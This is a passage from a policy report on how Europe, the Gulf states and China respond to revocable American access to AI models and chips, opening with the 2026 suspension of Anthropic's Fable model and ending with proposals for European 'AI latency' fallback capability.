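Anthropic complied but objected, arguing that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It later found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in restoring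 its product, so these results would be more convincing if someone else repeated the tests. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center examined Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The Trump administration seems to have wanted a short suspension. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release "as soon as possible." Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although the filter also flags harmless requests more often. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable worldwide the next day. The company was still negotiating wider access to Mythos for its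 other American and foreign partners.

In a letter described in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. A European bank that uses Fable could lose the model if Anthropic breaks these commitments, even though the bank is not a party to them.

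### An accident or a threat?

European customers had done nothing to cause the suspension, and behaving better would not have prevented it. The same was true when the AEC refused new enrichment contracts in 1974. The AEC exempted three countries, but DW reports that Washington refused Britain's request for an exemption in June 2026.

Europe had also promised nothing in return for access. Its companies were ordinary paying customers, and the EU had not agreed to give up training its own frontier models. In the terms of the earlier example, the suspension raised p, the perceived risk of a wrongful cutoff, but had no bearing on q, the chance of a cutoff after a real breach, because Europe had no promise to breach. The suspension can therefore show whether a cutoff makes governments want insurance, but not that insurance weakens restraint.

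Politicians quickly called the order a "kill switch," meaning a foreign government's power to shut off technology that others depend on. Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. Nick Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), calls the fears overblown. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to an alleged security flaw, with export controls the only tool the administration had. He argues that the administration could coerce its allies without ordering some of the country's most profitable companies to turn customers away.

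The terms of the order support this reading. It covered foreigners everywhere, and the conditions for lifting it concerned Anthropic's safeguards and its cooperation with Washington. European governments did not have to change any policy to get Fable back.

Anthropic's poor relations with the administration gave outsiders some reason to doubt the official explanation. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. But the government also asked OpenAI that month to delay the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and limit access to a small group of vetted partners, which makes it less likely that the government was simply punishing Anthropic.

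An innocent explanation for a cutoff should reassure customers only a little, because a hospital that loses a model is just as badly off whether the cause was a mistake or malice. The motive still helps in judging whether a cutoff will happen again, since a government that acted in haste can improve its procedures. An executive order from early June had already set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give officials up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to trusted partners. Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of safeguard failures with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, partly because governments have no agreed standard for when to act. If these measures work, the United States will probably recall fewer models after release, though it may delay more of them beforehand.

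The direct loss was probably small. Fable had been on sale for three days, so few organizations can have come to rely on it, and its users could return to the models they used the week before. For an interruption of this length, the obvious substitution hedge is a contract with a second supplier or an open-weight model ready to run. Another American company would be a weak second supplier because the US government can restrict it too, as OpenAI's delay showed. An open-weight model such as Kimi avoids that problem. Kimi matched Fable in Anthropic's test of the disputed vulnerabilities, but that is weak evidence of how well it would replace Fable in other work.

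A future cutoff could last longer. In June, American customers lost access along with everyone else, which gave Washington a strong reason to settle the matter quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House official, told users to expect to have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. If providers become able to check nationality reliably, the government could cut off foreigners with much less disruption to Americans, and would face less pressure at home to restore access.

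### What European leaders asked for

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in France. Euronews (2026) reports that America's allies arrived unsettled. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that "we won't buy any models" from companies whose service someone could switch off overnight. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was more conciliatory. eWeek's *Europe's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Urgency After Anthropic Restrictions* reports that she told the leaders it was in the mutual interest of Europe and the United States for Europeans to be able to use the best models safely.

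Many of the first reactions called for European frontier models. 24 Chasa's *"Политико": Ограниченията на САЩ за Anthropic оголиха зависимостта на ЕС от AI*, which retells a Politico report, quotes politicians from across the spectrum. The leader of France's far-right National Rally said that nations that did not quickly develop their own models would depend increasingly on others' decisions. Aura Salla, a conservative Finnish member of the European Parliament, wanted Europe to reserve its data and market for European technology so that it could build leading models. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe proposed a law favoring European technology and priority access to low-carbon electricity for European companies.

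A European Commission spokesman said the suspension further underlined the need for technological sovereignty. Aziz-Rohlje's statement for the liberal group in the European Parliament, *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), condemned the American decision and called on the EU to accelerate investment in research and computing. Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the suspension as a significant step toward making cutoffs of foreign services normal, and proposed measures for greater European autonomy.

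The Decoder reports that several European scientists saw the suspension as a wake-up call but disagreed about how to respond. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy was struck that one foreign order could shut down a model overnight, yet he argued that digital sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency. A government can keep services running with a good enough model and the chips to run it. Replacing Fable with an equally capable European model would cost far more, because the government would have to keep competing with the leading American companies as their models improve.

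### Plans that predate the suspension

The table compares the main European programs by when they became public and how much money stands behind them.

| Program | Public before June 12? | Money | Officials' stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gigafactories | Yes, February 2025 | Commission has allocated €1 billion; public total could reach €10 billion | Computing capacity and strategic autonomy |
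| Next Frontier AI (Germany) | Yes, by February 2026 | Up to €25 million per team | Independence from models built elsewhere |
| European Future AI Initiative | Yes, in outline by February 2026 | Private partners have pledged €800 million, partly in kind | Breakthroughs made in Europe |
| Technological Sovereignty Package | Yes, June 3, 2026 | Target of €422 billion in total investment | Less dependence on foreign suppliers |
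| New financing for tech sovereignty | No, November 2026 | Estimated need of at least €500 billion; proposal to follow | Tech sovereignty |

The gigafactories, large data centers for training AI models, would add the most hardware. The European Commission (2025) announced four sixteen months before the suspension. On July 30, 2026, it invited bids for up to seven (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). The plan combines up to €10 billion in EU and national money with at least €20 billion from private investors. According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, the Commission had so far allocated only €1 billion. It expected another €4 billion from the EU's next long-term budget but admitted this was uncertain while governments were still negotiating.

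Four smaller sites would hold 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips each, and three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000 each. If companies built all seven, Europe would gain 220,000 to 600,000 chips. Construction would start in 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. Only equipment already in place could have helped during the 18-day suspension in June, so these sites are insurance against a much longer loss of access than Europe has experienced.

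Seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on December 2, with the Commission's support. It will set up a nonprofit laboratory due to start work in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The French presidency valued the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is cash, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The €800 million from private partners covers five years and includes computing time and engineering help. The governments have not yet committed their own share. They are studying whether to provide 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, or less than half of the smallest gigafactory.

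The initiative probably started as the "European Frontier AI initiative" that Bertuzzi (2026) described in February in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. That project was also a nonprofit laboratory that planned to work on models of the physical world and create spin-off companies, but it had no settled funding, location or leadership. If so, it gained sponsoring countries and private pledges between February and December. The suspension may have helped persuade these backers, but ten months is also a normal time for a plan of this size to develop.

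The laboratory's research program also makes it an odd response to the loss of Fable. It intends to look beyond chatbots to new training methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. Its founders favor open science but have not decided how they will license the models. A breakthrough could reduce Europe's dependence in the long run, but the laboratory does not promise a replacement for the models companies use today.

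A closer replacement is the open model for which the Commission chose a developer one week after the order. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn will build a model with more than 400 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*. Users will be able to keep copies, as a substitution hedge requires. But the contest had opened in February, so the choice of developer was not a response to the suspension. The German competition also began before the suspension. Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, SPRIND, offers public money to up to ten teams and would help up to three finalists raise as much as €1 billion each, according to its page *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*

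### Did the suspension cause the spending?

The suspension came too late to be the origin of most of this spending, but the fear of losing American technology is older and could have motivated it. Donald Trump's claims on Greenland and a trade dispute had already made European governments less willing to depend on American cloud services, chips and models. Reiners adds that the export controls on AI chips under both Biden and Trump had increased support for relying less on the United States. Von der Leyen gave the reason for a substitution hedge on June 3, nine days before Washington cut off access. Presenting the sovereignty package, she said that "we cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running, as Fortune (2026) reports.

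Europe's intentions are easier to establish than Japan's were, because European officials openly say they want insurance. But governments that want to subsidize domestic industry for other reasons can also use the insurance argument. The sovereignty package aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, which would bring investment and jobs even if American models stayed available. Brazil's generals made similar use of the AEC's 1974 suspension.

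The best evidence that the suspension changed anything would be new government funding justified by the suspension. The closest thing to this is von der Leyen's estimate, after a November summit in Dublin, that Europe needs to invest at least €500 billion in tech sovereignty. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the Commission would follow the estimate with a financing proposal and that EU leaders would discuss AI again on February 5, 2027. The new figure is €78 billion above the June target, which covered total investment over a decade in areas from semiconductors to open-source software, but the two may not include the same things. Both figures come from the Commission, which has an interest in a larger budget.

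Large EU funding totals are a poor measure of new effort. In *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*, Warso (2026) argues that the Commission tends to assemble them from money it has already committed, because it cannot create new funds outside the EU's seven-year budget. In 2018 it set a goal of at least €1 billion a year for AI, and in April 2026 it celebrated earmarking €1 billion. She breaks down the €200 billion that von der Leyen announced in February 2025 into €50 billion from existing public programs and €150 billion in pledges from private investors, some of which might have come anyway. If the Commission's financing proposal relies on similar sources, it will be weak evidence of how the suspension affected Europe.

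The suspension added urgency to Europe's plans and united European leaders behind frontier models of their own, according to Semafor. It probably also made the existing programs easier to defend in budget negotiations, which may turn out to be its main effect. The €4 billion the Commission still hopes to obtain for gigafactories is a good test of this effect, because national governments have to agree to the money and could spend it on something else.

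### Companies kept buying American

Businesses have been less eager than politicians to seek independence from American suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, published while the suspension was still in force, notes that the French technology group Thales and the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica had both signed agreements with Google Cloud in May. Francesca Musiani of France's national research center told the magazine that most European businesses put productivity and competitive performance ahead of full control over their AI and data, though sovereignty was becoming more important to them. American suppliers offered better performance and let businesses start sooner.

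The two agreements show what companies chose when the risk was already a prominent political topic, but they came before the suspension and so cannot show how companies reacted to it. Both deals promised a "sovereign" cloud, and some analysts expect more firms to combine American and European services. This may be rational for a single firm. A company that moves to a weaker model loses money every day, whereas a cutoff may never come, and if it does, the company's competitors will probably lose the same service. A government has more reason to pay for a reserve because it has to worry about every hospital and bank failing at once.

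Chinese open-weight models could change that calculation. Reiners thinks European buyers may find models such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi irresistible because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. A firm that switched to them would save money and gain a hedge against Washington. It would also rely on Chinese technology just as European governments are growing more worried about the security risks of Chinese products.

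European governments kept working with the United States. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies, although it did not get the guarantees of future access it had asked for. It has also sought a partnership with Canada to strengthen its bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. Japan, too, bargained for firmer terms when it could not be sure of American consent.

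### The chips inside the hedge

The planned European data centers will depend on American suppliers. Before bidding for the gigafactories closed, the Commission signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the sites obtain advanced chips. AMD is also a founding partner of the European Future AI Initiative. Members of the European Parliament and industry representatives have asked whether the gigafactories would prolong Europe's dependence. A senior Commission official conceded that American chip suppliers were "omnipresent" but said other suppliers could contribute when the sites upgrade their equipment.

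This is still some protection, because a government could run an open model for years on chips already installed. The gigafactories are meant for training as well, so they would also give Europe part of a breakout hedge if it ever joined an agreement to forgo frontier models. To prevent this, an American government would have to act before the chips arrived, by refusing to license them or attaching conditions to their use.

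## Licensed AI chips: acceptance in the Gulf, refusal in China

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia already buy American AI chips under license, with conditions. Neither makes chips, and both have large AI plans that depend on hardware Washington could cut off. When the United States offered China an older but still powerful chip in early 2026, the Chinese government let only a small share of the supply into the country. None of the three states promised to give up training frontier models, so their choices, like Europe's, cannot show how hedging affects restraint.

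### What the Gulf states agreed to

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest AI campus outside the United States. At full capacity, it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). G42, an AI company backed by Abu Dhabi, is developing the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners.

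Saudi Arabia's program runs through Humain, a company owned by its sovereign wealth fund. On November 19, 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that hours later the Commerce Department authorized up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for Humain and the same number for G42. Humain's authorization covered about 6% of the chips it planned to buy.

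A later Humain order covers about 6,000 similar chips using 14 megawatts (MW), according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). At that rate, 35,000 chips would need roughly 80 MW, less than half of the first 200 MW phase in Abu Dhabi. Approving chips in installments let Washington stop after any installment, as KEDO could with its oil.

The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements. G42's chief executive said his company had safeguards against diversion of the chips and unauthorized remote access, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The White House said the UAE had also agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own.

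The limits on Gulf ties to China are narrow. G42 divested from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, but two Abu Dhabi state funds still invest in China, and Huawei's cloud service has operated in Saudi Arabia since 2023 (EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026)). American rules require a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever it operates (Mondaq's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*). Remote use is harder to police, and critics fear that Chinese customers could rent G42's computing power without acquiring the chips (Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026)).

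In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, gave the UAE better terms. Its Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), lets Emirati government agencies and eight American companies receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can do so too, but only until April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies or BIS renews their approval. The rule does not define what becoming an American company would involve.

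Saudi Arabia still depends on licenses that the United States can revoke for a particular product or user. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that this access "may be ephemeral." The Emirati status is probably less secure than it seems next to Saudi Arabia's licenses, because BIS introduced it without advance notice or public comment and could use the same legal exemption to withdraw it just as quickly.

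Much less capacity is running than the two governments have announced. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE was almost finished in October 2026, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?*. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Humain has Nvidia and AMD systems in service and is targeting 1.7 GW in 2027. But its latest Nvidia agreement covers only 84 MW, most of it from mid-2027.

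### What a cutoff could reach

Washington could do the most damage by stopping future deliveries, because most of the planned chips have not arrived. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is 4% of the full campus.

Chips already in the Gulf are harder to take back. American export rules restrict transferring them to another user within the country but do not disable them. Their owner could keep running open-weight models on them with the software it already has. Over time, though, the owner would need spare parts and security updates, and much of the software on Gulf systems comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle.

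The effect of a cutoff also depends on who operates the data center.

| What Washington stops | Site run by an American company | Site run by a local company |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Expansion ends | Expansion ends |
| Repairs and software | Operator withdraws its staff and services | Existing software runs, but faults build up |
| Use of installed chips | Operator can lock customers out at once | Owner can keep going, at the risk of penalties |

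Anthropic withdrew Fable on the evening of the American order, which shows how fast a company can lock customers out. The Emirati authorities could seize an American-run data center, but they would get the machines without the operator's staff, accounts or supply of parts, and they would be unlikely to receive more chips.

The July rule gives the UAE one way to hold chips more securely, by letting government agencies, including the defense ministry, receive them directly under an approval with no expiry date. Agencies that owned and ran enough chips would have a substitution hedge supplied by Washington. The approval does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so the agencies would need their own technical staff.

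Members of Congress want tighter control of exported chips. Hancock reports that supporters of several chip bills hope to attach them to the annual defense policy law. One bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to include a way to verify their location. That would help the United States detect diversion, but it would not by itself let anyone disable a chip.

War has already interrupted service in the Gulf. In March 2026, strikes damaged two Amazon data center zones in the UAE, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of them. The UAE now plans to replace its single campus with smaller, hardened sites, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026).

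Local control does not help against this threat and may make it worse. Amazon can move work to data centers abroad, while a government running its own servers may have nowhere to move it. Some Emiratis have discussed a "digital embassy," meaning servers in another country that remain under Emirati ownership and law. Estonia keeps copies of its main government databases in Luxembourg on similar terms. But a Gulf state that did this would then depend on its host.

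### Hedge or industrial policy?

Abu Dhabi founded an AI university in 2019, and its state research institute released the open-weight Falcon models in the first half of 2023. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to parts of the Middle East only later that year. Falcon would still work after a cutoff, which makes it useful in a substitution hedge, but the timing suggests that Abu Dhabi developed it for other reasons.

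Humain's range of suppliers looks more like insurance. The company buys from AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, and has an agreement with the French developer Mistral. But AMD and Qualcomm chips need the same American approvals, so they protect Humain only against trouble at Nvidia, such as the upheaval after chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026. Mistral offers some protection against losing American models, though its models would still run on American chips in Saudi Arabia.

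Humain's choice of customers is clearer evidence of industrial policy. It has set aside 50 of the 84 MW in its new Nvidia agreement for an American client (The National, *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius may take another 50 MW at a separate site. A government building reserve computing capacity for its hospitals and banks would have less reason to rent so much of it to foreign customers.

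Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a more deliberate hedge, which would include stockpiles of advanced chips, work that can move between suppliers, and open-weight models in case access to proprietary ones ends. Abu Dhabi clearly has the models, but neither Gulf state has announced a chip reserve. The UAE could now build one because the July rule doesn't limit how many chips approved Emirati buyers can import, but Saudi Arabia would need US licenses for the extra chips.

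Gulf investors are instead tying themselves more closely to the United States. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42 is expanding a data center in New York from 18 to 60 MW. These assets would be poor insurance against a cutoff because Washington could freeze them, but they give American companies and investors a reason to oppose one. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argues that the Gulf gains autonomy by becoming integral to America's computing network.

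This strategy is meant to lower p, the chance of a wrongful cutoff in the earlier example, while a hedge reduces the loss if one happens. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) also lists aligning with a superpower and hedging as separate approaches. The UAE has chosen this kind of dependence before, when it renounced uranium enrichment in its nuclear agreement with the United States.

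Alignment also carries risks. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a June 2026 workshop, warns that a country may be able to use its leverage only once before providers find alternatives. Ties to one administration can also become a liability under the next. An Abu Dhabi company bought 49% of the Trump family's crypto venture, and Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether that influenced the chip approvals. Soliman doubts that even a Democratic Congress would reverse the policy, because American cloud companies now depend on the Gulf as well.

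### China is offered chips and holds back

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, keeping its computing speed low enough to comply with American limits, but in April 2025 the US government imposed a license requirement that halted sales. The government reversed its position in July, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

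He gave Beijing a strong reason to refuse. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had a hidden way for outsiders to track or disable it. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

In December 2025 Trump offered the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms the following month. The bureau would consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal. Total shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and Chinese buyers had to screen remote users. An American laboratory also had to test each shipment before export. Because a Taiwanese company makes the chips, they had to be imported into the United States for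 testing, which incurred a 25% tariff.

Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, but China's government withheld permission for large imports. In July 2026 the government was considering allowing in about 200,000 chips, less than half of what Chinese companies had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Analysts cited in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the imports as temporary relief from a shortage of training capacity, with self-sufficiency still the goal. ByteDance and Tencent received approval for their first deliveries in August, seven months after the American rule. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of their allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

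By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong warehouses, and several large Chinese companies had received around 10,000 each, according to The AZB's *600,000 Nvidia H200 Chips Await Shipment to China Amid Beijing’s Import Curbs*, which retells a Reuters report. The warehouse figure comes from two unnamed people and needs some caution. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips of that generation to China for the quarter ending October 25.

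On November 17 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200 chips to China, without explaining why or for how long (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Nvidia's new board chair spoke of national security "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). A Chinese company that had planned around the H200 would have lost its supply ten months after the American rule took effect, even though Washington had not withdrawn its permission.

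### How good are China's own chips?

James writes that domestic chips have cornered the Chinese market. But they could have done so even if they are inferior, because American export controls and Chinese import restrictions keep out much of the competition.

Prices are a better guide to the chips' quality. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally import, cost more than 20 million yuan. Buyers would not pay so much if they could get comparable performance from Huawei. The AZB also reports that Chinese alternatives still cannot match the H200, especially for training with Nvidia's software.

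Output has also been a constraint. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw US export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is a third of the number of H200s reported in Hong Kong, although Huawei has probably increased production since then.

Huawei compensates partly by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix system, launched in 2025, connects 384 of them. On paper it was faster than Nvidia's 72-chip system of the time, but it used about four times as much electricity. It is an expensive but workable substitute for a country with plenty of power.

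### Would China have substituted anyway?

Unreliable access probably led Chinese companies to switch to domestic chips sooner. They preferred Nvidia's chips and had built their software around them, so few would have switched to Huawei while Nvidia's best products were available. American controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won on performance. The Trump administration accepted this argument when it relaxed the controls in 2025, reasoning, as Reiners notes, that restricting China's access would only cede market share to Huawei. Huang had lobbied for the change on similar grounds, though Nvidia stood to gain from it.

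However, China was trying to replace foreign chips before the United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to it in 2022. The Chinese government created a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014, and Huawei announced its Ascend AI chips in 2018. China also kept restricting imports after the United States offered the H200, which suggests that restoring access would not have ended the policy.

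That last point is weaker than it looks, because Washington never offered reliable access. The supply was capped and taxed, the licensing policy could be reversed, and Washington had cut off the H20 a few months earlier. A government that expected another reversal would have limited imports, and so would one that wanted self-sufficiency no matter what. Telling the two apart would require an offer like the 30-year consent that Japan obtained in 1988.

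The behavior of Chinese companies helps separate the two explanations. They requested more than 400,000 H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered over three million less powerful Nvidia cards that comply with American rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. Without government pressure, these companies would still depend heavily on American hardware. The Chinese government wants them to replace more of it than they want to, much as European governments have sought more independence from American AI than European businesses have.

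Most likely, China would have pursued its own chips anyway, and the controls made that policy easier to impose and gave Huawei a protected market sooner. It is hard to say how much time this saved. The United States also restricted the equipment needed to make advanced chips, which slowed Chinese production while the chip controls increased demand for Chinese chips. Selling China more Nvidia chips would therefore reduce its incentive to substitute domestic ones, but the equipment restrictions would remain the main obstacle to making them.

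China's different approaches to training and inference look like hedging. Officials wanted companies to use limited numbers of H200s for training but to give domestic chips priority for inference, the everyday running of finished models. A cutoff during training would delay the next model, but one that stopped inference would interrupt services people already use. Giving domestic chips priority helps protect those services. The preference may also simply reflect what domestic chips do well, since inference is less demanding than training.

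### Why the responses differ

A chip industry has enormous fixed costs, which China can spread over a very large market. The three million cards its companies ordered are more than 40 times the number of chips Washington authorized for G42 and Humain in November 2025, though each card is much less powerful. China also had Huawei and a large electronics industry to build on. The Gulf states have cheap energy and capital but can't quickly use them to produce advanced chips.

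The UAE and China can also expect different treatment from the United States. BIS justified the UAE's new status partly by citing the country's help against Iran and its investments in America, so the UAE has some reason to think that cooperation will keep the chips coming. In its rule for China, BIS said it wanted to keep the buyer's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding America's. Chinese companies could therefore expect tighter limits if the chips helped them catch up, however well they behaved.

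Without American chips, China would move more slowly and spend more, while the Gulf states would lose nearly all of their planned computing capacity. In the earlier formula, the Gulf's potential loss L is therefore very large, but the share s that a domestic hedge could save is close to zero. China faces a higher p and can already replace part of what it would lose.

Saudi Arabia is a small test of whether states hedge just because their access can be revoked. Its access is easier to revoke than the UAE's and its defense ties to the United States are weaker, yet Humain expanded its Nvidia commitment three months after the UAE alone received the new status. Saudi leaders may have nothing better to hedge with. Huawei's cloud service in the kingdom could become an alternative, but relying on it more heavily might lead the United States to deny Humain its next license.

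## Measuring latent AI capability

Anyone who knows how many AI chips a country has can estimate how long it would need to train a model of a given size. That time is a first measure of the country's latent capability. It indicates how soon the country could replace a model it had lost or break a promise not to train one.

### Europe's case for "AI latency"

A month before the United States suspended Anthropic's models, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed that Europe acquire "AI latency," the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access to the best ones. Ward-Jackson and McBride think Europe can't afford to compete at the frontier, and they cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technology would take $300 billion and a decade to build. But they also think that if Europe only bought other countries'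 AI, it would have no fallback in a crisis.

The idea of latent capability comes from nuclear strategy, and Japan is cited as the clearest example. But most of Japan's plutonium came from its energy program, so Japan is a doubtful model for a planned reserve like Europe's, which would be a hedge from the start.

Waiting for all of Europe to agree could take too long, so Ward-Jackson and McBride would begin with a coalition of willing countries. Each would need a national center of open-source expertise, such as the French company Mistral or an expanded version of Britain's AI Security Institute. The coalition would then put five things in place:

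- A permanent program that adapts the leading open-weight models. It would fine-tune them (train them further on new data) and distill them (train smaller models to imitate them). Singapore's state-backed SEA-LION program already adapts American and Chinese open-weight models.
- High-quality datasets and shared computing on home soil, with enough capacity for serious training runs.
- People who understand every stage of building a model, from preparing data to safety testing, so that foreign suppliers are not the only ones who do.
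- Governments that buy some open-source AI and regularly practice switching between models.
- An agreed trigger for using these resources in a crisis.

The trigger would work like Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest that sudden export restrictions, or a loss of remote access that affects critical sectors, might activate it. The coalition would then expand its work and might build a full-scale general-purpose model. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect that countries without an agreed threshold would be unable to act just when they needed to move fast.

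The June suspension shows how hard it would be to set the threshold. The sudden export restriction ended remote access, but it lasted only 18 days and affected products that had been on sale for three days. A sensitive trigger would have started an expensive training effort that nobody needed by the time it produced anything. A trigger that required serious harm would not have been activated in June, but it would also delay the response to a longer cutoff. One option is to separate the use of stored models from the training of new ones. A hospital can switch to a stored model without asking other countries, so only the decision to train a new one needs a collective trigger.

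Most of the proposal is a substitution hedge. If Europe ever agreed not to train frontier models, the capacity to train a full-scale model would become a breakout hedge, and the trigger would be a published plan for breaking that promise after a cutoff. Such a plan might discourage a wrongful cutoff, but it might also lead the provider to ask for more inspections or offer less.

### Is a second-best model worth having?

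Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay written days after the suspension began, sets out an argument against fallbacks of this kind. If the best AI systems give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and allies cannot count on American access, then a country without its own frontier system is at the mercy of those that have one, and anything less than building one is "sovereignty theatre." Leicht estimates that a serious attempt by a coalition of middle powers would cost roughly $500 billion over four years and require about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. He says his chip estimates may be well off but expects them to be the right order of magnitude.

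The argument depends on two assumptions that Leicht, among others, has disputed. Fast followers might do well enough, or allies might negotiate dependable access. But he thinks recent evidence favors the pessimistic case.

Even in that case, the value of a fallback depends on what the country was using AI for. A tax office that loses the newest model can probably do nearly all the same work with one from the year before. A military that has to defend its networks against the newest model may get little from an older one. In the earlier formula, s, the share of the loss that a hedge avoids, could be close to 1 for the tax office and close to 0 for the military. Ward-Jackson and McBride mostly promise to keep essential services running, which a second-best model can do. They also claim that latent capability would deter coercion. Leicht's objection is stronger here, because a good-enough substitute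 would do little to deter a provider that controls a decisive technology.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Chinese developers release the weights of leading models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, so six months is also a rough guide to how far behind an open-weight fallback would be. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes the same lag for a generic follower, within a range of four to eight months proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These figures estimate the gap between rival developers, and an open model may be further behind on some tasks than on others.

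The lag would also depend on the terms of the agreement. If the provider kept developing models while the recipient refrained, a stored model would fall further behind every month. If everyone paused, the stored model would keep its relative value, so the substitution hedge would be worth more.

### From chips to days

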